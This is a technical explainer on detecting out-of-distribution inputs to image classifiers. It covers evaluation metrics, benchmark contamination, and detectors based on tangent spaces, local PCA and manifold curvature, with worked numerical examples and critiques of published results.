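# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with tangent spaces and curvature of the training data

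## What out-of-distribution detection is, and the geometric terms it needs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A standard example starts with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures that Krizhevsky and two colleagues assembled in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classifier has one output per class and converts the ten outputs into probabilities that add up to 100%. It has no output for "none of these", so it labels a picture of a camel as one of the ten classes. The label might be horse or deer, but it could also be an unrelated class such as truck.

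A classifier's probabilities, when taken at face value, are poor warnings of unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand back control when it encounters a strange scene. To do this, the car needs a signal that the scene is strange, which OOD detectors try to supply.

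In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one. Inputs under semantic shift belong to new classes, like the camel, while inputs under covariate shift belong to known classes but look different, like a blurred photograph of a dog. Most benchmarks require a detector to flag the camel and accept the blurred dog, because a good classifier should still recognise a dog. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, follows this rule and counts every input without semantic shift as ID. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a medical system, which may do better to reject any image that departs from its training data, even if it shows a known class.

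Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has practically none. These regions consist of pairs of an input and its label, but a detector in use receives only the input, so it has to judge from the input alone whether it is OOD. Much of the difference between detectors is in how they do this.

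### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x and flags the input when S(x) reaches a threshold λ. Here, a higher score means that the input is more likely OOD, although many papers use the opposite sign. A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without retraining it, which matters when retraining takes a lot of compute. Such detectors often work in feature space, the space of vectors that the network computes for its inputs, usually at the layer just before the output.

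Suppose a detector scores five ID inputs and five OOD inputs as follows.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| OOD scores | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The five OOD and five ID inputs form 25 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than four ID inputs, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Random guessing would give 50%.

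FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, 95% rounds up to all of them, and the threshold must be just above 0.7. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.6, which makes FPR95 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few highest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.7 had scored 0.95 instead, AUROC would have dropped from 92% to 84%, while FPR95 would have doubled from 40% to 80%. Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive when computing FPR95. Zhang and colleagues use OOD, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measure the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. On the ten scores in the table, this gives 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

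Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in deployment. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 50 false alarms and at most one true alarm per thousand inputs.

### The usual test sets

To test a detector, researchers choose one dataset as ID and other datasets, with different classes, as OOD. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) made this split systematic. Its near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, and its far-OOD sets also look obviously different. Zhang and colleagues extended the suite to larger datasets and about 40 detection methods, and set aside OOD images for tuning so that researchers don't have to tune detectors on the test images. Their main pairings of ID and OOD datasets are as follows.

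| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 and comes from the same larger collection, but it has 100 classes, so it provides new objects with hardly any change in photographic style. Some of these are very similar to CIFAR-10 objects. For example, Krizhevsky left pickup trucks out of both the automobile and truck classes of CIFAR-10, but "pickup truck" is a class in CIFAR-100.

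SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is an easy out-of-distribution test for a detector trained on CIFAR, because its images show house numbers rather than objects such as frogs. A detector that fails this test has a serious problem. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Netzer, Wang and colleagues, introduced the dataset, which contains more than 600,000 digits cropped from photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image.

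ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. With so many classes, it is hard to say which new ones are "near", so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because of how the test sets were sorted.

The breadth also makes it hard to find images with no ImageNet object in them. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD sets for ImageNet. They found ID objects in 59.5% of the images from a subset of Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 2.5% from the iNaturalist plant set. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect an OOD input.

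Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each image by eye and chose classes that were challenging and varied, so NINCO is a clean test but not a random sample of what a deployed system might meet. The OpenOOD suite still averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard. If a perfect detector gave the contaminated 41.6% of SSB-hard the same scores as other ID images, its AUROC on that set would be about 79%. Mediocre-looking ImageNet near-OOD figures may therefore partly reflect contamination.

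### Manifolds, tangent spaces and local dimension

A CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis is that real data concentrate near a smooth surface, the data manifold, whose dimension d is far smaller than the dimension m of the surrounding space. Levada (2026) describes the hypothesis this way, and the geometry that follows from it, in *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds*. How well real images fit the hypothesis has to be tested empirically.

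For example, if all the training data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin in the plane, then m is 2 and d is 1. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best fits the manifold there. At (1, 0), it is the vertical line that just touches the circle. The normal space contains all the directions perpendicular to the tangent space, here the horizontal direction.

A new input lies at (1.2, 0.1). Its offset from the training point (1, 0) is 0.2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The vertical part runs along the tangent, roughly where more training data would lie. The horizontal part lies in the normal space, and its length, 0.2, is the tangent residual. The input's true distance from the circle is 0.204, so the flat approximation works well at this range.

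At each point on a sphere in three-dimensional space, the tangent space is a plane and the normal space is the line through that point and the centre. For images, the normal space is the larger of the two. If CIFAR images lay near a 30-dimensional manifold, each tangent space would have 30 dimensions and each normal space 3,042, so an input could depart from the data in many directions.

Manifold curvature is how fast the tangent space turns as you move along the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.1 turns the tangent by 0.1 radians. On a circle of radius 10, the same step turns it by 0.01 radians, and on a straight line the tangent does not turn at all. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and the largest and smallest amounts are its principal curvatures. A sphere's principal curvatures are equal, while a cylinder bends around its axis but not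 along it. Levada estimates the mean curvature, which is the average of the principal curvatures. This is convenient but can mislead, because the upward and downward bends at the middle of a saddle can cancel, giving a mean curvature of zero where the surface is visibly bent. When the normal space has more than one dimension, the amount of bending also depends on which normal direction it is measured against.

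Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a point. It is 1 everywhere on the circle and 2 everywhere on the sphere, but it can vary within a dataset. If the data lie on a sphere with a thin wire attached, the LID is 2 on the sphere and 1 along the wire, so a detector that assumes a single dimension throughout will fit one of the two parts badly.

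In practice the manifold is unknown, and only a finite set of points near it is available. The usual way to estimate a tangent space from these points is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat space of a chosen dimension that minimises the sum of squared distances from the points to it. To apply PCA locally, one takes a training point's k nearest neighbours, subtracts their average, and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its direction. The d directions with the largest variance span the estimated tangent space, and the rest span the normal space. For example, take five points on the unit circle at angles of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 radians. Their variance in the vertical direction is about 285 times their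 variance in the horizontal direction, so PCA picks the vertical, which is the true tangent direction at angle 0. Because k neighbours vary in at most k − 1 directions, PCA on 20 neighbours cannot recover a 30-dimensional tangent space.

### Three meanings of "curvature"

Papers on OOD detection use the word "curvature" for at least three different quantities, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the others.

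- **Manifold curvature** is the turning of the tangent space just described. It is a property of the data.
- **Loss curvature** is how sharply a network's loss bends as its parameters or features change. It is a property of the trained model. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, base an OOD score on it.
- **Log-density curvature** means the second derivatives of the logarithm of a probability density. Barkley (2025), in *SCOPED*, uses their sum, together with the size of the first derivatives, to detect OOD inputs with a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise step by step.

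These quantities can differ widely, even for data near a straight line. Suppose the data scatter around the line with a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.1. The manifold curvature is zero because the line doesn't bend. The second derivative of the log-density across the line is −1/0.1², or −100. The loss curvature could take any value, because it depends on the network and the task it was trained for.

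Researchers do use some links between these kinds of curvature. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) study how diffusion models come to copy their training images, which is a different problem from OOD detection. Log-density curvature takes too much computation for them to measure during training, so they test whether the second derivatives of the training loss can stand in for it. That they needed to test this suggests the two are not interchangeable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) uses "curvature" in a fourth sense, for the bend in the path that a diffusion model follows between an image and noise.

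### Three views of what makes an input suspicious

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by whether their evidence comes from the classifier's outputs, its features, or a generative model. Detectors can also be sorted by what they treat as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. This gives three views, and detectors within one view can use different sources of evidence.

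Geometric methods flag an input that lies off the data manifold. They measure its distance from the tangent spaces of nearby training data and sometimes also use the manifold's curvature. Density methods flag an input that falls where training data are rare. Confidence methods flag an input for which the classifier gives no class a high probability.

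## The geometric view: distance to the tangent spaces of the training data

The simplest geometric test of an input is its distance to the nearest training point. Supporters of tangent spaces object that this distance includes harmless variation as well as the differences that make an input OOD. For example, a new photograph of a dog differs from the training dogs in pose, lighting and coat, which increases the distance without making the photograph OOD. The tangent residual excludes such variation if the data manifold contains it.

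Suppose an ID input lies on the manifold at a distance of 1 from its nearest training point, and an OOD input lies just as far along the manifold but also 0.2 off it. The OOD input's distance to the training point is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02. This is only 2% more than the ID input's distance, a difference that ordinary variation among ID inputs can easily hide. The tangent residual is 0 for the ID input and 0.2 for the OOD input.

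Large gaps along the manifold are normal, because even a big training set covers a high-dimensional surface thinly. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If 5,000 points are scattered evenly through a 30-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube needs sides of about 0.75 to contain one of them on average.

### Why distances lose contrast in many dimensions

These problems are usually called the curse of dimensionality. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed that under broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour (D_min) approaches its distance to the farthest point (D_max) as the number of dimensions grows, in the sense that the average of (D_max − D_min)/D_min tends to zero. In their experiments, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

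*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates the curse of dimensionality in OOD detection with 50,000 points scattered at random through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube must have sides of length 0.9958 to hold ten of the points, so the ten nearest neighbours of an input can come from almost anywhere in the full cube.

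They also prove a bound for detectors that estimate the density of the training data from the distance to the k-th nearest training point. The estimated gap in density between ID and OOD regions is at least the true gap minus an error of order (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), where N is the number of training points and m the number of features. With k = 50 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.50 for m = 10 and 0.98 for m = 342, the number of features in the network they used for CIFAR-100.

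This is weaker evidence against ordinary distances than it may look. The bound is only the separation the theory can guarantee, and a detector may do far better. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, the plain k-nearest-neighbour distance reached an average AUROC of 96.4% on far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Real features also don't fill a cube evenly. Beyer and colleagues identify high-dimensional cases in which distances keep their contrast. Data near a low-dimensional surface are plausibly one such case, since distances along a 30-dimensional surface behave much as they would in 30 dimensions. The geometric view assumes that data lie near such a surface, which makes ordinary distances more likely to work. The stronger argument for tangent spaces is the one about harmless variation, which holds in any number of dimensions.

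### From known transformations to estimated tangents

Tangent spaces entered pattern recognition in the 1990s as a way to classify handwritten digits. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker describe a handwritten 9 that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a stored 4 than to a stored 9, because the two 9s differ in slant and thickness. Rotating an image little by little traces a curve through pixel space, and combining several transformations traces a curved surface. They approximate this surface with its tangent plane at the image, which they compute by transforming the image slightly and recording how the pixels change. The tangent distance between two images is the shortest distance between their tangent planes.

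They used seven transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of squeezing and shearing, and a change in line thickness. When they slid a digit sideways, the ordinary distance to the original grew steadily, while the tangent distance stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels. The tangent distance changes little under small transformations but not under large ones, which is useful because a 6 should match a slightly rotated 6 but not a 9.

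On 2,007 digits from US mail envelopes, a nearest-neighbour classifier made 5.9% errors with ordinary distance and 2.6% with tangent distance. Two members of the group who labelled the same digits by eye made 2.5% errors. Adding line thickness to the list of transformations had reduced the tangent-distance error from 3.3% to 2.6%, which shows how much the method depended on somebody knowing the right transformations. Nobody has a complete list for photographs of dogs, and Simard and colleagues remark that thickness would be meaningless for speech or faces.

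In *K-Local Hyperplane and Convex Distance Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Vincent and Bengio took the directions from the training data, which removed the need for a list. For each class, they found the k training points nearest to the test image and drew the flat space through them. They chose the class whose flat space was closest to the image. They describe this as filling in missing training points between the existing ones. On the MNIST digits, the error fell from 2.95% with ordinary nearest neighbours to 1.26%.

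Both methods classify every input and reject none. They become OOD detectors if the distance to the flat space is used as the score. Research on outliers in databases had already used similar scores. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, measured how far a point deviates from its neighbours within a subspace that the neighbours determine. Their later *Outlier Detection in Arbitrarily Oriented Subspaces* let the subspace tilt to follow local correlations.

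### The local PCA detector, step by step

A detector of this kind works on a trained network as follows.

1. Run the training images through the network and store their feature vectors.
2. Compute the feature vector z of the test input and find its k nearest stored vectors.
3. Average these k vectors to get μ, and subtract μ from each of them.
4. Run PCA on the k centred vectors and keep the d directions with the most variance. These are the columns of a matrix U, with one row per feature.
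5. Compute the score S = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z − μ)‖.

The matrix UUᵀ projects the offset z − μ onto the estimated tangent space, and the double bars denote length, so S is the tangent residual. A program can compute S without building the large matrix I − UUᵀ, because S² = ‖z − μ‖² − ‖Uᵀ(z − μ)‖².

For example, suppose there are six training vectors in three dimensions, at (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1). They form a flat patch with a little thickness. With k = 6 and d = 2, the average is the origin and PCA keeps the two horizontal directions. An input at (1.5, 0.5, 0) lies in the plane of the patch, 0.71 from its nearest training point, and its score is 0. An input at (0, 0, 0.6) lies above the patch, only 0.5 from its nearest training point, and its score is 0.6. The second input is therefore more familiar than the first by ordinary distance, but less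 familiar by tangent residual.

The threshold has to be set using ID inputs outside the stored set. A stored vector is its own nearest neighbour, so it helps determine the flat space the detector measures it against, which makes its residual too small.

### Choosing k and d, and what the detector costs

The scores depend heavily on d. In the example, setting d = 1 treats the patch as a line and gives the two inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.6, which hardly separates them. With d = 3, the tangent space is the whole space, and every input scores 0.

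Vincent and Bengio ran into the same problem. Their flat space passes through all k neighbours, so its dimension grows with k, and their error on MNIST rose as k increased. Some of the added directions are noise, which the method treats as harmless variation. Once k exceeds the number of pixels, the flat space can reproduce any image, including nonsense. They tried restricting the flat space to the region between the neighbours (their convex hull) and, separately, adding a penalty for moving away from the neighbours' average. Both kept the error low at large k. They also suggested keeping only the leading principal components, as in step 4 above, but had no time to try it.

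With d fixed, increasing k averages out more noise, but the neighbours also reach further across the manifold, where it may have curved away, and into other classes. This leaves a small range of usable k. A hundred neighbours are 2% of a class in CIFAR-10 but 20% of a class in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. Tuning on OOD examples is also risky, because the best d for one kind of OOD input need not suit another. Errors in the estimated tangents make tuning harder still.

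The detector also needs much more storage than the classifier's output does. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet-1K, with 2,048 features per image at four bytes each, the vectors take up about 10 gigabytes. An exact search compares the input with all of them, which takes about 2.5 billion multiplications. Local PCA on 100 neighbours adds only tens of millions. One could run PCA in advance at every training point, but with d = 30 the stored directions would take up about 295 gigabytes.

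Running a rough search before computing tangent distances saves some of the time. Simard and colleagues used ordinary distance to pick the 100 closest stored digits and computed tangent distances only for those, which was about a hundred times faster and just as accurate. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2023) avoid models built from training features altogether because of their overhead. They instead score an input by the distance from its features to the classifier's decision boundaries.

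### Tangent distance as an OOD score

In *Characterizing Submanifold Region for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue directly for using tangent distance in OOD detection. They argue that other distance-based detectors overlook the structure of the data and rely on high-dimensional features in which distances are unreliable. Their score is the ordinary distance from a sample to the nearest "submanifold", their term for a flat approximation to a local region of the ID manifold. In the abstract, they claim only that their results are competitive with those of other post-hoc detectors on common and large-scale benchmarks, not that they are better.

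Li and colleagues expect OOD inputs to lie off the manifold by analogy with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. Earlier work on manifolds reported that adversarial examples lie in directions nearly perpendicular to the data. Li and colleagues reason that OOD and adversarial samples share imperceptible perturbations and a shifted distribution, so OOD samples should also lie relatively far from the ID manifold.

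The analogy fits some OOD inputs much better than others. A house number from SVHN, for example, is not an imperceptibly altered training image. A simpler argument applies to inputs with random disturbances, such as sensor noise. If the manifold has 30 dimensions and the feature space has 512, a displacement in a random direction has on average 94% of its squared length in the normal space, because 482 of the 512 directions are normal. But a camel's features are not a random displacement from a horse's. The network learned features that describe animals, so it may well place the camel along directions in which horses and deer already vary.

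Li and colleagues also report a theoretical analysis, which they say supports the claim that ID samples are likely to lie in high-density regions. This claim is only about ID inputs. No theorem about the training data alone can show whether OOD inputs leave the manifold, because that depends on the OOD inputs.

### One flat space or many

Most detectors that use residuals run PCA once on all the training features, rather than fitting locally, and score an input by its distance to that single flat space. This takes far less computation and memory. For 512 features and a 29-dimensional space, the detector stores about 15,000 numbers, against 25.6 million for the full set of CIFAR-10 features.

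Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, give some evidence that one flat space can be enough at the end of a network. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that 29 of the 512 dimensions at the layer nearest the output kept 99.5% of the variance. In layers further from the output, the features spread over nearly all the available dimensions. They compared the PCA residual with a version based on kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear function to the features before fitting a flat space, and so fits a curved surface in the original space. The AUROC figures below are for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

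| Layer | Features | Dimensions for 99.5% of variance | PCA residual | Kernel PCA residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 29 | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Further in | 256 | 239 | 48.5% | 92.4% |
| Furthest in | 512 | 463 | 77.2% | 98.5% |

At the middle layer, the flat residual is slightly worse than guessing and the curved fit is better than guessing, but near the output the flat fit works better than the curved one. This would make sense if the last layer straightens the data out and the inner layers leave them curved, but the pattern isn't universal. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, kernel PCA lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 79.3% to 75.9% at one inner layer and raised it from 93.2% to 95.8% at another. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines which non-linear function to use.

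A single flat space also covers the empty regions between classes. For example, two classes in three dimensions might be centred at (−5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0), each varying only along the second axis. A two-dimensional PCA on both classes together keeps the first two axes, so an input at (1, 0, 0) has a residual of 0, although no training point is near it. Local PCA with d = 1 on neighbours from the class at (5, 0, 0) gives the same input a residual of 4. Ndiour and colleagues suggest fitting a separate flat space to each class, a compromise that takes little computation and works when each class has enough training images.

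Another problem with the single-space residual is that it grows with the length of the feature vector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that the offset from the average is typically longer for ID inputs than for OOD ones, which can cancel the effect of the angle. An ID offset of length 10 at 10° to the flat space has a residual of 1.74. An OOD offset of length 4 at 25° has a residual of 1.69, so it is scored as more familiar than the ID input despite its larger angle. Dividing each residual by the length of its offset corrects the order, giving 0.17 for the ID input and 0.42 for the OOD one. *GradPCA* (2025), which applies PCA to a network's gradients instead of its features, uses an angle for this reason, and credits Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution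 Detection*, with showing that the angle is often more informative. *ViM* (2022) instead combines the residual with the classifier's outputs.

P-OCS (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*) is a more elaborate detector built on the same single flat space. It splits each feature vector into a part in the flat space and a residual r, multiplies the residual by a random matrix A, and scores the input by how far this moves the residual, ‖(A − I)r‖. The matrix combines a random rotation with a random scaling of each direction. If the rotation is uniformly random and the scalings are independent draws from one distribution, the average squared score is a constant times ‖r‖². So on average P-OCS ranks inputs in the same order as the plain PCA residual, and it is unclear what the random matrix adds.

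Huang and colleagues nevertheless report a large gain from the perturbation. On a set of skin photographs, P-OCS reached an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%, while the version without perturbation had 99.77% and 42.04%. The last two figures can't both be right. An FPR95 of 42.04% means that 42.04% of OOD inputs score below the top 5% of ID inputs. At least 2.1% of all ID-OOD pairs are therefore ranked in the wrong order, which limits the AUROC to about 97.9%. The perfect result also depends on the choice of layer, since the AUROC was 82.8% at the network's final block and 100% after averaging over image positions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that PCA assumes a flat space and suggest kernel PCA or manifold learning as an extension.

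A different response is to train the network so that flat spaces fit its features. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn one flat space for ID features and another for those of auxiliary outliers, and train the network so that each set lies close to its own space and far from the other's. The score is the squared residual to the ID space minus the squared residual to the outlier space, and a higher score indicates an OOD input. Unlike a post-hoc detector, this method requires training the network, and it also needs outliers that resemble the OOD inputs it will encounter in use.

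### Keeping the relevant features instead

Ghosal and colleagues also address the curse of dimensionality through training. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, makes each class output depend only on the features that contribute most to it for a given image. The output for the dog class, for example, might use only the features for tails and noses. After training, they scale each feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th nearest training vector as the OOD score.

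With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, this cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 47.2% to 31.3%, compared with the same distance on an ordinarily trained network. On the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. Keeping about a quarter of the features worked best, and keeping 5% did noticeably worse. The choice of features also mattered. Keeping a random quarter during training gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and keeping the least relevant quarter gave 64.0%.

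The gain may come less from lower dimension than the method's name suggests. The final distance uses the whole feature vector, so the method changes the features but not the number of coordinates in the distance. Its logic is also nearly the opposite of the PCA residual's. Ghosal and colleagues treat features that don't help classification as a nuisance, while a residual detector looks for OOD inputs along directions where the training data hardly vary.

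The two ideas are compatible, because different OOD inputs can differ from the training data in different directions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) measures nearest-neighbour distances both inside the main flat space and in the directions perpendicular to it. On sensor failures such as Gaussian noise, its AUROC was 94.9%, compared with 79.7% for the baseline. The random-direction argument predicts a large normal component for noise, so this result is stronger evidence for using normal directions to detect noise than for using them to detect new classes.

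### Two built-in weaknesses

A tangent space extends infinitely beyond the training data, so an input can be far from the data and still have a small tangent residual. In the example with six training vectors, an input at (100, 0, 0) is 98 away from its nearest training point but has a tangent residual of exactly 0. Fitting the tangent space only to the input's nearest neighbours doesn't prevent this, because its nearest neighbours are still those six vectors. Any OOD input that exaggerates a normal variation, such as an extreme version of a familiar pose, could go undetected for the same reason if its features move along the tangent space.

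The obvious fix is to limit how far the flat space extends, as Vincent and Bengio did with their convex hull and their penalty. Simard and colleagues tried a similar limit because they worried that two tangent planes might meet at a distant, meaningless point, but it brought no improvement. They explain that planes in a high-dimensional space are mostly perpendicular to each other, so the planes' closest points were already nearby. This result came from seven tangent directions and ordinary digits, and it doesn't apply to a detector with dozens of estimated directions and inputs of any kind. Such a detector can instead add a second score for distance within the tangent space, though this score also includes some of the harmless variation that the residual was meant to remove.

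The other weakness is that a flat tangent space does not fit a curved manifold exactly. Close to the point of contact, the gap between the two grows roughly with the square of the distance, so neighbours twice as far away produce about four times the error. ID inputs then get positive residuals even when they lie exactly on the manifold, and the residuals are largest where the manifold bends sharply or the training points are sparse. With a single threshold for all inputs, false alarms are concentrated in those regions, and raising the threshold to avoid them makes the detector miss more OOD inputs near the flatter parts. A smaller k reduces the misfit but makes the tangent estimates noisier, so some detectors add a second-order correction for curvature instead.

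## The geometric view with curvature added

Near a training point, the gap between the flat tangent space and the curved manifold depends mainly on how the manifold curves there and how far the input lies from that point along the tangent space. A detector with an estimate of the curvature can therefore predict the gap and subtract it.

### The quadratic term

Take a training point p on the manifold as the anchor, and split the offset of an input from p into a part t in the tangent space and a part n in the normal space. The tangent residual is the length of n. If the input lies on the manifold close to p, then

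n ≈ ½ II(t, t).

Here II is the second fundamental form, a function that turns a tangential offset into a normal one and so describes how the manifold bends at p. It is quadratic, so doubling t makes it four times as large, and on a flat manifold it is zero. The second-order score is the normal offset that remains after subtracting this term:

S = ‖n − ½ II(t, t)‖.

*Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2017) bounds the remainder for a point on the manifold at distance r from the anchor. Without the quadratic term, the remainder is at most r²/(2τ), where τ is the reach of the manifold. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The reach is small if the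 manifold bends sharply or if two parts of it nearly touch. With the quadratic term, the remainder is at most a constant times r³, if the manifold is smooth enough. Halving the distance to the anchor therefore cuts the bound by a factor of four for a flat patch and eight for a curved one.

To estimate the bend from data, Aamari and Levrard take all training points within a chosen distance of the anchor. They fit the tangent space and the quadratic term together by minimising the sum of squared remainders. Without the quadratic term, this is local PCA with offsets measured from the anchor instead of from the neighbours' average.

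### The circle, worked through

Suppose the training data again lie on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, with the anchor at (1, 0). Then t is an input's vertical coordinate and n is its horizontal coordinate minus 1. The quadratic term is −t²/2, with a minus sign because the circle bends inwards.

| Input | On the circle? | t | Tangent residual | Second-order score | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
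| (0.921, 0.389), at angle 0.4 | yes | 0.389 | 0.079 | 0.003 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0) | no | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| (1, 2) | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.24 |
| (−1, 2) | no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.24 |

The genuine point at angle 0.4 has a higher tangent residual than the false points at (0.97, 0) and (1, 2), so no threshold on the residual can accept it and flag them. Subtracting the quadratic term reduces the genuine point's score from 0.079 to 0.003 but leaves the score of (0.97, 0) unchanged, because t is zero there. A threshold of 0.01 then accepts the genuine point and flags both false ones.

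The quadratic term isn't enough on its own. The curved patch is a parabola, which follows the circle near (1, 0) but then extends to infinity. It passes through (−1, 2), so that point gets a score of 0 even though it is 1.24 from the circle. A flat patch fails at (1, 2) for the same reason.

### Limiting the length of a patch

To fix this, the detector uses each patch only for inputs whose tangential offset is at most some limit ρ. With ρ = 0.4, both (1, 2) and (−1, 2) are out of range of the patch at (1, 0). If they are also out of range of every other patch, the detector flags them regardless of their scores.

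With this limit and a threshold of 0.01, the patch at (1, 0) accepts a slightly curved strip about 0.8 long and 0.02 thick. Eight evenly spaced anchors cover the circle, and the accepted region becomes a thin ring. Flat patches would need about 40 anchors to fit the circle as closely. This difference grows quickly with dimension, because a surface needs patches in every direction.

Choosing ρ for real data is hard. Aamari and Levrard guarantee their expansion only within a quarter of the reach at most, which would be 0.25 on this circle. The fit is still good at 0.4, so this limit is conservative, but the reach of a real dataset is unknown. One could instead choose ρ so that nearly all held-out ID inputs fall within the range of some patch. But training points are far apart in high dimensions, so ρ has to be large. The flat misfit is then also large, which makes a correction more valuable,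 but the quadratic term is less accurate at that distance.

### A missing arc

Suppose now that the training data cover the whole circle except the arc between 2 and 3 radians. An input at 2.5 radians is OOD because no training data occur there. But it lies on the circle, so its distance from the circle is 0, and measuring that distance more accurately cannot help detect it. The same problem would arise if a new class fell in a gap between known classes on a common surface, as camels might between horses and deer.

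The limit ρ can help with this. If the nearest anchors are at 2 and 3 radians, the input's tangential offset from each is 0.48, so a detector with ρ = 0.4 flags it. But if the gap were shorter than about 0.8 radians, the patches on either side would cover all of it. The limit also depends on the input's distance from the training data rather than from the surface, so it has the usual difficulty in high dimensions, where ordinary gaps between training points can be as wide as a missing region.

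### Full quadratic patches and spheres

A quadratic patch requires many more numbers than a flat one. If the manifold has d dimensions, the quadratic term has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients for each normal direction. With 512 features and d = 30, that is 465 coefficients in each of 482 directions, or 224,130, compared with 15,360 numbers for the tangent directions. Storing the quadratic term at each of the 50,000 training points of CIFAR-10 would take about 45 gigabytes.

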